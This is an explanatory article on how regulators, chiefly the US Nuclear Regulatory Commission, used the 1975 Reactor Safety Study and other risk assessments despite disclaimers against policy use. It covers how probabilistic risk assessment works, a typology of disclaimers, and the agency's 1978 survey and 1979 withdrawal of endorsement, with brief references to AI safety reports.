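# Use of Risk Assessments in Regulation Despite Disclaimers Against Policy Use

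## Kinds of disclaimer and kinds of regulatory use

A risk assessment is a study that estimates how likely some harm is and how severe it would be. Government agencies use these studies when they license nuclear reactors, limit exposure to chemicals and, more recently, write rules for developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The people who carry out the studies often attach a disclaimer that limits what the study claims or what others may use it for. They write, for instance, that they have not judged whether the risk is acceptable, that they recommend no policy, or that no regulator should base a decision on their figures. Regulators have still used many studies that carry such disclaimers.

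One of the best-known examples is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the accident risk at American nuclear power plants. The NRC inherited the study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, when it took over reactor regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and described the risk to the public as comparatively small. Rasmussen's team added that the study "made no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks" and left that decision to "a broader segment of society". Two pages earlier in the same short summary, they had suggested that their results might help society decide how far to rely on nuclear power. Whether the disclaimer kept the study out of regulation depends on what exactly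 it excluded and on how regulators then used the study.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Rasmussen's team had to calculate the risk of reactor accidents rather than count them, because American commercial plants had run for only about 200 reactor-years and no core had melted. They used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities of component failures and human errors to estimate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. PRA breaks a rare accident into events common enough to count. For example, hardly anyone will ever see fifty coin flips in a row come up heads, but the probability can be calculated from a single flip, which gives heads half the time. One half multiplied by itself fifty times is roughly one in 10¹⁵.

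According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts begin with the outcome they want to avoid, usually damage to the reactor core, and list the initiating events that could lead to it. For each initiating event, they draw an event tree that branches at every safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence.

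Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks with a frequency of 10⁻³ per year, or once in a thousand years on average. Two safety systems, A and B, can each cool the core without the other. System A fails one time in a hundred (10⁻²) and system B one time in ten (10⁻¹). The tree then has four paths:

| System A | System B | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | 10⁻³ × 0.99 × 0.9 | 8.91 × 10⁻⁴ | safe |
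| works | fails | 10⁻³ × 0.99 × 0.1 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | safe |
| fails | works | 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | safe |
| fails | fails | 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | damaged |

The calculated frequency of core damage from this cause is 10⁻⁶ per year, or once in a million years. A real PRA has thousands of paths. Analysts add up the frequencies of those that end in core damage, and the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* calls the total the core damage frequency. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) calculates that if 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 10⁻³ per year, the expected number of damaged cores in ten years would be one.

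The failure probability of each system comes from a second diagram, the fault tree. The analyst starts with "system A fails" and works backwards through the possible causes until every branch ends in an event whose probability can be estimated from past records, such as a pump failing, a valve failing or a maintenance worker making a mistake. The probabilities of two faults (very nearly) add if either is enough to cause the failure, and multiply if it takes both. Rasmussen's team illustrated this with the electric supply to a plant's safety systems. The supply needs alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls, so if each has a probability of 0.001 of failing, the supply fails with a probability of about 0.002.

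Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, and often they are not. If a maintenance error disables A and B together with a probability of 10⁻³, the chance of losing both roughly doubles, from 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻³, and core damage rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If B cannot run without A, the 10⁻¹ drops out of the calculation and core damage rises to 10⁻⁵ per year, ten times the original figure, though neither system has become less reliable in isolation. Rasmussen's team called these common mode failures, considered them the most uncertain area of the study, and warned that assuming independence can lead to serious errors. The NRC has since concluded from operating experience and later PRAs that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, because they can defeat the redundancy that designers built in.

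The inputs are also rough. Most of the component failure rates in the *Reactor Safety Study* had uncertainty ranges spanning a factor of 10 or 100, and a few spanned 1,000. The *Reactor Safety Study* argued that a risk assessment can often be useful despite an error of a factor of 10. That is plausible for comparing reactors with hazards thousands of times more likely, but much less so when the estimate is just under a regulatory limit. Uncertainty also grows as the analysis moves outward from the reactor. A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage, a Level 2 PRA estimates how much radioactivity escapes, and a Level 3 PRA estimates health effects and economic losses, which depend on such things as wind and rain.

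An event tree can't determine whether 10⁻⁶ per year is low enough. That requires a standard from outside the analysis, which a PRA can leave others to set. A safety case, the document that many people now want from AI developers, has to apply such a standard itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that draws on evidence to show that people can use a system safely enough in one particular setting. The safety case sets out the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Whoever writes a safety case therefore makes the judgement that Rasmussen's team declined to make, so any disclaimer is mostly about scope.

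### Five kinds of disclaimer

Some risk assessments estimate the size of a risk without judging whether people should accept it. The *Reactor Safety Study*, by Rasmussen's team, is one of these, so a regulator who cites it as having found nuclear power acceptably safe misreports it. Its disclaimer still allows a regulator to compare the core melt figure with a limit that the agency chose and to defend that limit in public. The *Report to the American Physical Society by the study group* on reactor safety did not cover the need for nuclear power or its benefits, and included a request that readers not treat it as a net assessment. Someone else must supply that missing information for a decision, but regulators can still use the report's safety findings.

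Other authors decline to recommend a policy, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. The report "does not make specific policy recommendations", and neither it nor its advisory panel endorses any regulatory approach. The sentence just before the disclaimer gives the report's aim as bringing together scientific evidence "to support informed policymaking". Policymakers are therefore meant to use the report, but they cannot honestly claim its authority for a particular measure, for instance by telling a parliament that it calls for licensing.

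Another kind of disclaimer limits how much weight a study may be given. In January 1979, after an outside review group had criticised the *Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's secretary, Samuel Chilk, sent instructions to the agency's staff. *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979) states that the study's probability estimates should not serve as "the principal basis for any regulatory decision". Staff could still use the estimates to compare alternative designs or requirements, provided they explicitly considered the review group's criticisms. This restriction came from the study's sponsor more than three years after publication, not from its authors. If the rule had said only that the study could not be the *sole* basis for a decision, the agency could have relied on it almost entirely, as long as it also cited something else. The word "principal" rules that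 out, but leaves room for dispute about how much weight the study actually carried.

Authors and sponsors may also mark a study as a draft, or as research that carries no regulatory approval. The NRC's *Master List of L3PRA Project Public Reports (Drafts for Comment)* labels volumes of a large Level 3 PRA as drafts. A draft label means that the text may change, and it no longer applies once the final version appears. The NRC also cautioned in the draft reports that, because of limits on time, resources and plant information, readers should not take the inclusion of an approach as an endorsement of it "for regulatory purposes". A later report from the same project repeats this caution with slight rewording. The caution concerns methods, not numbers, and in the paragraph immediately above it in the draft, the NRC proposes that the project's methods and insights could inform regulatory and policy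 issues for new reactor designs. Read together, the two passages let a regulator use a technique from the project but not treat its inclusion as proof of NRC approval.

The last kind of disclaimer is legal boilerplate. The *Reactor Safety Study* opens with a notice that neither the United States nor the NRC gives any warranty or accepts liability for the accuracy, completeness or usefulness of the information. This notice allocates legal blame if the information turns out to be wrong, and does not warn against relying on the study. The same formula appears on documents that agencies commissioned in order to use them. *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Fleming 2003) advises the NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on how to use PRA in decisions, and it carries a notice disclaiming liability for "any third party's use".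 The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* has the same wording. An agency is hardly a third party to its own report, so the notice does not cover the NRC's own use of the contents.

European practice is similar. Vanschoren (2025) wrote *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. A notice at the front disclaims responsibility for any use of the publication and states that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. It also gives the work's purpose as scientific support for European policymaking. The statement about the Commission's position limits attribution, but neither it nor the liability clause restricts how the publication may be used.

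### What regulators do with a study

A regulator makes principal-basis use of a study when a decision rests mainly on the study's numbers. In the pipe-break example, the regulator would license the plant because 10⁻⁶ per year is below a limit of, say, 5 × 10⁻⁶. The decision then depends on the accuracy of the absolute figure. If B turns out to depend entirely on A, the true value is 10⁻⁵, which exceeds the limit.

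Relative use does not need such accurate numbers because the regulator only compares options or ranks dangers. If an engineer proposes a better system B that fails one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, core damage falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per year. The improvement stays tenfold even if pipes really break ten times as often as the analysts thought, because the error affects both designs equally. This consistency is the best argument for allowing comparisons while barring reliance on absolute values. But once the analysis includes the maintenance error that disables both systems with a probability of 10⁻³, the better system B only reduces core damage from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year, less than a twofold gain for the same money. Omitting a shared cause can therefore distort a comparison as well as an absolute estimate. Chilk's condition fits this problem because it let staff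 use PRA techniques to rank accident sequences only where the cases were similar enough that poor data would not invalidate the comparison.

In supporting use, the regulator reaches a conclusion on other grounds and cites the study as confirmation. This can easily happen in nuclear regulation, because the older approach to safety, which engineers call deterministic, does not need a PRA. In its policy statement on PRA, the NRC (1995) described that approach as considering a set of challenges to safety and determining how plants should deal with them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General emphasised that the agency wanted PRA to complement deterministic requirements. Supporting use is the hardest kind to verify from outside, because an agency that would have decided differently without the study can still write that the study merely confirmed its view. The NRC says it uses PRA both to confirm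 that rules are rigorous enough and to justify new requirements, and the second purpose may well go beyond support.

In method use, an agency adopts a study's techniques but not its numbers, as when it draws its own event trees for a different plant with different data. The NRC (1979) accepted the criticism of the *Reactor Safety Study* and, in the same announcement, supported the extended use of PRA in regulatory decision-making. A study can thus shape regulation for decades through its methods, even after it is no longer accepted as a source of figures.

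In a bare mention, a document refers to a study but no decision depends on the reference. For example, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a web page that describes the *International AI Safety Report*, names its Australian contributors and repeats the report's statement that it makes no specific policy recommendations. Citations like this are easy to collect but provide very little evidence of influence.

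Setting the disclaimers against the four substantive uses, and taking typical wording at face value, gives the following picture:

| Disclaimer | Principal-basis use | Relative use | Supporting use | Method use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgement on acceptability | open, if the regulator supplies the standard | open | open | open |
| No policy recommendation | open | open | open | open |
| Not the principal basis | forbidden | open | open | open |
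| Draft or research only | depends on wording | depends on wording | depends on wording | open, but the study's use of a method is no endorsement |
| No warranty or liability | open | open | open | open |

Only one cell is a flat prohibition. Much of the conflict between disclaimers and regulatory use is only apparent, because most disclaimers never excluded the use in question.

### The test for each case

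Real disclaimers are less clear-cut than the kinds in the table, so each case raises four questions: what exactly did the authors or the sponsor disclaim, who used the study, what did they use it for, and did that use break the disclaimer's terms?

It matters who uses a risk assessment because disclaimers differ in whom they bind. NRC staff had to follow the orders in Chilk's memorandum, but courts and foreign regulators could at most treat it as a reason for caution. An author's own disclaimer is usually not legally binding, though a regulator who ignores it risks criticism and perhaps a weaker defence of the decision.

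Agencies sometimes consider for themselves whether a use conflicts with a disclaimer. In a paper on options for treating accident risks in environmental impact statements, NRC staff listed among the arguments against one option that people might construe it as partly contrary to the Commission's policy statement on the *Reactor Safety Study*. The staff treated this as a disadvantage to weigh against the option's benefits rather than a bar, alongside the extra work the option would create and the doubts it might raise about past decisions.

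The European benchmark study shows that one of the questions can have a firm answer when another does not. The user was the European Commission. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the expert work behind the series to which Vanschoren contributed "informed" the Commission's guidelines on the obligations of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. "Informed" could mean anything from supporting use to principal-basis use, so the third question has no firm answer. The fourth does, because the notice only disclaims responsibility and attribution and so sets no terms that the Commission could have broken by using the work.

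## How the Reactor Safety Study entered licensing, 1974 to 1978

The *Reactor Safety Study* grew out of an older report that had embarrassed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1957, Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in a report known as WASH-740 that 3,400 people could die and property damage could reach $7 billion if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. Nobody could calculate how likely this was. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the AEC polled experts, settled on roughly one in a million per reactor per year, and conceded that no one would ever know the exact figure. This left the AEC without a calculated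 probability to cite against opponents of nuclear power, who could quote the death toll.

An update begun in 1964 produced worse results, because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material. One contractor estimated from very little operating data that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which mixed data with judgement, put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. AEC staff considered these estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

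By 1971 several people and institutions were asking for a better accident study. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska requested the unpublished WASH-740 update and got a promise of a new study instead. A federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental impact statements. The AEC left the worst accidents, which it called Class 9, out of those statements as too unlikely to matter, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted support for that claim. According to Wellock, Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who planned the study with Norman Rasmussen, wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" But Hanauer still wanted to attempt the probabilities, because a report on consequences alone would have repeated WASH-740.

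In August 1972, the AEC's chairman told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in a letter that the study would provide a basis for recommendations on extending or changing the Price-Anderson Act, the liability law. The NRC quoted the letter in its 1979 policy statement, which Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the agency's staff, sent to the judges in a licensing case. Commissioners still disagreed years later about how the study and the act were connected. In the NRC (1978) transcript of a December meeting, John Ahearne takes the letter as clear proof of why the AEC did the study, and Victor Gilinsky recalls that the final report came out a few days before a legislative deadline. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, was unsure whether the link was a cause or a coincidence. But the letter shows that before Rasmussen's team had estimated anything, the AEC had told Congress it meant to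 use the study for policy.

### The estimates and the comparisons

The study took three years and about 70 person-years, and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail, Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2, and extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, 100 reactors would have a melt about once every 200 years. The team nevertheless estimated that the danger to the public was very low, which means they expected the average melt to cause few early deaths.

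The Reactor Safety Study's executive summary, written for general readers, begins by comparing nuclear risks with other risks. A table gives an individual's chance of dying in a year as one in 4,000 from motor vehicles, one in 100,000 from air travel, one in 2 million from lightning, and one in 5 billion from accidents at 100 nuclear plants. Charts show other kinds of accidents as about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plant accidents to kill large numbers of people, and about 1,000 times more likely to cause comparably expensive damage.

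These comparisons put deaths from cars and lightning, taken from national statistics, beside nuclear deaths calculated from event trees and fault trees. The charts include only people who would die soon after an accident, because Rasmussen's team had no comparable data on delayed deaths from other disasters. The Reactor Safety Study reports later cancers separately and says they would be hard to detect among the normal number of cases. The notes to the charts give the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

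The disclaimer comes after these comparisons. In the text the NRC published, the sentence that declines to judge whether nuclear risks are acceptable opens with a reminder that the study has compared them with other risks. A careful reader could separate the estimate from the judgement. But a table that puts the risk from reactors far below the risk from lightning strongly suggests that the reactor risk is acceptable, and the NRC soon made that judgement in its own announcements.

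The press release of 30 October 1975 called the study a realistic assessment, and the NRC's chairman said its overall conclusion was that the risk was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks. This comparison was within the disclaimer's terms. Other official statements went further. Dell Bunch, who briefed the commissioners in December 1978, cited one to the effect that the report confirmed the Commission's conviction that plants meeting its regulations were safe. That statement credited the study with a judgement that Rasmussen's team had declined to make.

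### A policy of waiting, and a policy that disappeared

The AEC released a draft of the study for comment in August 1974. In its Interim General Statement of Policy that year, the agency told staff to wait before using the draft in licensing. L. Manning Muntzing, the director of regulation, explained the rule to Rasmussen in the cover letter to the staff's comments on the draft (AEC 1974). The staff would take further steps to evaluate and apply the study's methods and results only after outsiders had commented and the agency had issued and evaluated a final report.

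The interim policy seems to have been reassuring as well as cautious. NRC staff later told the EPA, in wording modelled on the policy, that the study indicated the Commission's approach to safety had been successful and accident risks were lower than most other risks. If the policy made the same claim, the AEC was already using the study to defend its overall approach to safety while postponing its use in individual cases.

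Muntzing's staff had good reasons to wait. They agreed that the overall risk was very low, and thought the draft substantially overestimated the frequency of core melts. But they found that Rasmussen's team had dismissed severe earthquakes with too little analysis. They warned that weak failure data might matter more for the intermediate probabilities than for the overall risk, and repeated the study's own advice to take great care before using any of its numbers for another purpose. Licensing engineers mostly need the intermediate probabilities, such as how often a particular pipe breaks or valve sticks, and errors that cancel out in the overall risk may not cancel out there.

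In February 1975, eight months before the final report, some NRC staff gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards an analysis of power supplies that used data from the draft Reactor Safety Study. They concluded that a second immediate connection to the electricity grid would not make much difference. In June, staff used the study's accident probabilities in a memorandum to help choose a threshold below which plants would not have to be designed for a certain control-rod accident, though they based the threshold mainly on a different report. Both uses were modest, but Muntzing had said the staff would not apply the draft's results before there was a final report to evaluate.

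Once the final report was complete, the NRC needed a policy to replace the interim one. In October 1975 a small group of staff, including Darrell Eisenhut, spent two weeks reviewing the report while it was going to press. Their review of 28 October included a draft policy for using the study in licensing. After a meeting with the commissioners, the group issued its review on 15 November without that section, and without the name of Martin Walsh, who had worked on it. Eisenhut told the commissioners in 1978 that the group had not felt able to support an overall policy after two weeks with an incomplete text. The group had not seen the executive summary or the details of the model used to predict deaths and damage.

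This was a fair reason for not adopting a policy in November 1975, but it doesn't explain why so little followed in the next three years. In May 1977 the Commission gave its staff guidance, and Harold Denton, the head of reactor regulation, said that the growing use of the study was consistent with it. Bunch told the commissioners that the agency had for several years relied on general advice to be careful, and that no directive restricted the use of the study's numbers.

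### The EPA's warning

According to the NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS Reactor Safety Study Working Group Meeting* (1977), EPA representatives feared that people would misapply the study's results, models and techniques. They wanted the NRC to keep a high degree of control over the study's use, at least internally, and to document misuse by the public quickly.

William Rowe, who ran the EPA's radiation programmes, praised the study but described the limits of its results, which covered the first 100 light-water reactors (the ordinary American type) for the next five years. He did not think they applied to offshore plants, breeder reactors or later periods, and considered them only a rough guide to the risk near any particular plant.

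Rowe also thought it right that the study did not define acceptable risk, and wanted the NRC to define it openly, through a new regulation or a general environmental impact statement. Rowe thought the agency was already deciding this case by case, perhaps improperly. When licensing staff set a maximum probability for the failure of a reactor's shutdown system, they were in effect declaring a plant safe enough.

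In July 1976 the EPA asked the NRC to say how much risk was acceptable. Rowe complained that the NRC's reply of 18 November missed the main point. That reply is almost certainly the NRC's letter to Rowe of the same date, which contains the reassuring words from the interim policy. The disclaimer had left the judgement of acceptable risk to society, and the NRC was the agency best placed to organise that judgement, but it answered instead that the risk was lower than most others.

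Saul Levine, who had managed the study day to day and was by then a senior NRC official, told the same meeting that the study did not purport to be useful for policy decisions and that the NRC was not using it for them. The 1972 letter to Congress contradicts the first claim. As for the second claim, NRC staff had cited the draft study to the Joint Committee in 1975, in a discussion of whether a $560 million liability limit was enough. Five months after Levine spoke, they used the study again to assure a congressman that an accident costing more than the limit was extremely unlikely.

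### The survey of 1978

The NRC first tried to count its uses of the study after Harold Lewis, a physicist, and a panel of outside reviewers had criticised the study. On 27 October 1978 the agency's executive director, Lee Gossick, asked the main offices to list every use in licensing and sort the uses into five categories. Denton's office coordinated the answers and added a sixth category for uses that did not fit. Denton reported the results on 11 December in a memorandum, which the staff lawyer, also named Lewis, later enclosed with the policy statement. The table gives the totals the offices reported and the number of items Denton's office described after it removed duplicates and reclassified some of the rest.

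| Category | What staff did with the study | Reported by offices | Described after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | relied on an absolute risk figure for a specific decision | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | used absolute figures, but only to compare risks | 27 | 9 |
| 3 | used its figures or analyses to illustrate or confirm a conclusion, or to help choose a requirement | 63 | 88 |
| 4 | changed its values to fit other data, then used them | 12 | 12 |
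| 5 | used its methods without relying on its numbers | 63 | 47 |
| 6 | other, including cases where staff considered the study and rejected it | 8 | 9 |
| Total | | 177 | 167 |

Denton's covering text gives eight items for the last category, but the list includes a ninth, which had arrived on 8 December. The supporting uses are numbered from 1 to 88, so the rise from 63 to 88 is not a misprint. Removing duplicates can only lower a count, so Denton's office must have moved at least 25 items from other categories into supporting uses.

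In 1976 the NRC's head of research testified about the study and its results in a court case over whether the Price-Anderson Act was constitutional. The research office listed the testimony as reliance on absolute risk figures. Denton's office reclassified it as a supporting use because no licensing decision had rested on it. The trial court had ruled against the government, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. As NRC staff understood it, the reversal did not depend on the study's numbers. The new label is defensible for a survey of licensing, but it makes the testimony look like background material, even though the AEC had ordered the study for use in this dispute.

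Only two items remained that had used the study as a principal basis. One was a draft comparison of the health effects of coal and nuclear power, which drew on the study's accident estimates. NRC staff had used the same method in hearings and environmental statements. Denton saw no need to reopen those decisions, but wanted the final version of the comparison to include a wider range of accident risks.

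The other concerned anticipated transients without scram, in which a reactor fails to shut down automatically after a fairly common disturbance, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. NRC staff had proposed loosening the safety objective for such accidents from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year, using the study's core melt probability as a benchmark. The looser objective is 2 percent of the study's total of 5 × 10⁻⁵. This benchmark has the odd effect of allowing a higher probability for any single kind of accident when the study's estimate of the total is higher. Denton listed the proposal as one of three items that the NRC should reconsider, and staff were already reviewing how much it depended on the study.

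The second item for reconsideration was the Clinch River breeder reactor, a planned plant with a different design and coolant. Staff wanted it to be about as safe as ordinary reactors in the worst accidents, so they used the study's estimates of how long a containment building would hold after a core melt to help set its requirements. Rasmussen's team had excluded breeder reactors from the study. The staff could argue that they used the study only for the ordinary reactors' side of the comparison, but they still had to assume that the same containment time indicated the same level of safety in a very different reactor. The project was inactive by 1978, and Denton recommended reconsidering the matter only if the project revived. The third item was direct current (d.c.) power.

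The other supporting uses range from trivial ones, such as letters to members of the public that quote the study, to important ones that helped keep particular plants running. In 1977, NRC staff cited the study's pipe failure probabilities in support of letting three reactors with leaking steam generator tubes, two at Surry and one at Turkey Point, operate for another 60 days. They also cited its component failure data to support a six-month exemption from an emergency cooling rule for San Onofre. At Nine Mile Point, the owner cited the study to justify leaving some catwalks inside part of the containment for five months, and staff recalled accepting the owner's position as the basis for continued operation.

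These uses may have been more important than the word "supporting" suggests. Staff could use the deterministic rules described earlier to show that a plant complied, but not to justify running one that didn't. That usually required arguing that an accident was unlikely in the meantime. With a pipe-break probability of 10⁻⁴ per year, a figure that staff used in the Beaver Valley hearing, the chance of a break within 60 days is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Staff also cited other grounds, such as recent inspections and cautious operating conditions.

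In several cases, NRC staff also made decisions without relying on the study. A working group on earthquake risks at Tennessee Valley Authority plants considered using it to identify accidents in which an earthquake melts the core, but advised against doing so. That advice fits the criticism that Muntzing's staff had made in 1974. In other cases, staff imposed or proposed requirements that the study did not support. They looked in it for evidence that a new rule on cooling after shutdown would reduce core melts, found that the rule would not change the study's results, and recommended the rule anyway. They also went ahead with fire protection measures after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant, although the study had concluded that the fire did not affect its overall assessment of the risk.

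At a hearing on 21 July 1977, a staff witness said that the NRC had not adopted the study, or any similar procedure, in its licensing reviews. This denial is harder to accept at face value, because the Surry and Turkey Point decisions were only months old and, six days earlier, staff had used the study's core melt probability to tell the Advisory Committee that the public was adequately protected from failures of d.c. power. The witness may have used "adopted" to mean formally approved.

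### The core melt figure inside a supporting use

A reactor's safety systems need d.c. power for their controls, so plants have two separate supplies. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Advisory Committee, had described an accident in which a plant loses both and the core melts. NRC staff estimated 5 × 10⁻⁹ per year for Epler's scenario of two independent failures at the same time, and less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a common cause that disables both supplies.

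Neither number shows by itself whether the danger is small enough. The staff compared each with the study's overall core melt probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Epler's scenario came to 0.01 percent of the total and the common cause to less than 1 percent, which they called negligible. The comparison needs the study's absolute figure as its denominator. If that figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the share changes by a factor of ten too:

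| Overall core melt probability per year | Share from a common-cause loss of d.c. power, at 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ (the study's figure) | 1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% |

A contributor of 10 percent would be hard to dismiss. The AEC's regulatory staff had told Rasmussen that the draft's core melt frequency was substantially too high, but the final report barely changed it, from one in 17,000 to one in 20,000. If the staff were right, the total was too high, and dividing by it made d.c. power look less important than it was.

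The staff could have argued that the upper estimate for d.c. power, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, was tolerable whatever the study's total was. But they would then have needed a limit to compare it with. According to Wellock, the AEC's staff had informally used a limit of 10⁻⁷ for any single accident scenario, and the estimate was five times that. This does not prove that the plants exceeded the limit, because it applied to major accidents and not every core melt releases much radioactivity. Still, the staff based their conclusion on a comparison with the study's total, and they might have reached a different one using the older limit.

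Denton's memorandum describes this as using the study to confirm the staff's conclusion. The 1977 statement, however, presents the two comparisons and continues, "We conclude, therefore, that adequate protection of the public health presently exists". The staff promised further studies to add confidence, and Denton reported that they would reconsider the issue as part of that work.

The same reasoning appears in other items on the list. Staff found that the chance of a flying piece of a broken pump flywheel leading to a core melt was less than 2 percent of the study's total core melt probability. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, they accepted the chance of a valve failure during an earthquake because it was small compared with the same total and because the plant had another way to remove heat. Each comparison may be reasonable on its own, but fifty problems that each add 2 percent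 would together double the core melt probability, and comparing each problem with the total separately would not reveal that increase.

### Two readings of the same record

Denton concluded that many documents mentioned the study but that it had played a substantive part in only a few licensing matters. On this reading, staff had applied it cautiously, mainly to supplement or confirm their ordinary analyses. Much supports this. About 50 large reactors were already operating when the final report appeared, so the study can't have been the reason for licensing them. The rejected uses show that staff did not defer to it automatically. Staff also used it to argue for stricter rules, for example by citing its finding that core melts were more likely to follow a failure to remove decay heat than to follow a large pipe break.

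D. L. Basdekas, an NRC engineer, had written to the Commission's secretary two weeks before Denton reported, arguing that reliance on the study had contributed to faulty regulatory decisions and faulty statements to Congress about the importance of certain safety problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, argued more broadly that the Commission's belief in reactor safety depended on the study. If the NRC accepted that the study was discredited, the group argued, it would have to establish the safety of reactors again through a formal rulemaking. Bunch told the commissioners that most staff did not regard the study as discredited, and that its role had been supplementary.

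The linchpin claim is too strong for licensing as a whole, because the AEC had licensed plants without the study. Basdekas's claim is harder to dismiss, because Denton conceded much of what it depends on. He acknowledged that some correspondence and analyses had not made clear how far they relied on the study, and that most of the correspondence did not properly explain the uncertainties. He also admitted that no one could tell from the record how far the study had influenced the staff's views. The survey was not an independent check, since the offices reported on their own conduct and an office that had made many of the decisions sorted the results. An NRC (2024) catalogue entry lists a further staff review of licensing actions that relied on the study, including issues that the Union had raised.

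The list shows that some conclusions depended on a number the reviewers had just called into question, but not that any decision was wrong. It is good evidence that the study influenced regulation, but weak evidence of harm. Denton's word "confirm" fits a case in which staff would have decided the same way without the study. The record does not show whether they would have done so for the d.c. power statement and some of the temporary exemptions.

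The commissioners discussed the survey on 14 December 1978 and could not agree on what should follow. Ahearne had understood Harold Lewis to say that the uncertainties ruled out even comparisons, though Ahearne accepted that they mattered much less when staff compared like with like. Bunch defended careful use of the study's numbers as the best available. Commissioner Peter Bradford pointed out that the NRC had recently answered a member of the public's request for government reports on nuclear safety by sending the executive summary, which the reviewers had by then called a poor description of the study. Gossick was not sure what had happened and promised to check. Hendrie adjourned the discussion, and the rules for using the study remained as general as they had been since the draft policy disappeared in 1975.

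## How the study stayed in use after the NRC's 1979 withdrawal

Five weeks after Hendrie adjourned the December meeting, the commissioners agreed on a policy. Hendrie (1979) sent it to the chairmen of three congressional subcommittees on 18 January, along with Samuel Chilk's instructions to the staff from the same day. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. The staff could still use most of the rest under certain conditions. Those conditions, and the Three Mile Island accident ten weeks later, largely determined how the study continued to influence regulation.

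### What the reviewers found

The NRC had set up the review group in July 1977, after Representative Morris Udall wrote of his misgivings about the study, especially its summary. Harold Lewis chaired the group, which had seven members. They included Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, one of the study's critics; Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who had been associated with the study; and William Rowe, the EPA official who had described the limits of its results. In the NRC transcript of the December meeting, Dell Bunch says that the members ranged from ardent supporters to passionate critics. Findings that such a group could agree on deserve some weight, although the agreed wording also hid disagreements.

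The group could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the error bounds. This was partly because failure data were scarce, nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistics were questionable.

The study's charts gave the nuclear probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. If that factor applies to the core melt figure of one in 20,000 per reactor per year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a melt between once in 40 years and once in 1,000 years. If the true factor is 50, the range is once in four years to once in 10,000 years. Both ranges have the same central estimate, but only the narrower one is reassuring.

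The reviewers called the executive summary a poor description of the report. It understated the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the probabilities, so it could give readers a more favourable view of reactors than the study justified. Lewis told the commissioners that it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, not a summary, and that it should not have been attached to the report. The group also found that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, which Rasmussen's team had declined to do. The NRC's own reviewers thus confirmed that the disclaimer had not prevented this use.

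The peer review had also been weak. Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms of the draft, and the text was so unclear that outside experts had trouble following its reasoning. NRC historian Thomas Wellock quotes "indefensible" and "incoherent" from the review in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a 2011 post on the agency's blog.

But the reviewers approved of the study's use of event trees and fault trees, which they considered the best available way to estimate accident probabilities when combined with adequate data. They thought the study gave the most complete single picture of those probabilities, and they credited it with showing that consequences other than early deaths matter.

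### What the Commission withdrew and what it allowed

The staff had wanted a milder statement. Their December draft criticised how the Commission and staff had described the executive summary, but not the summary itself. Bunch argued that the study group had written the summary, not the AEC or the NRC. When Ahearne asked whether he was sure that none of the authors had worked for either agency, Bunch conceded that some had been on detail from one. The final statement instead withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary.

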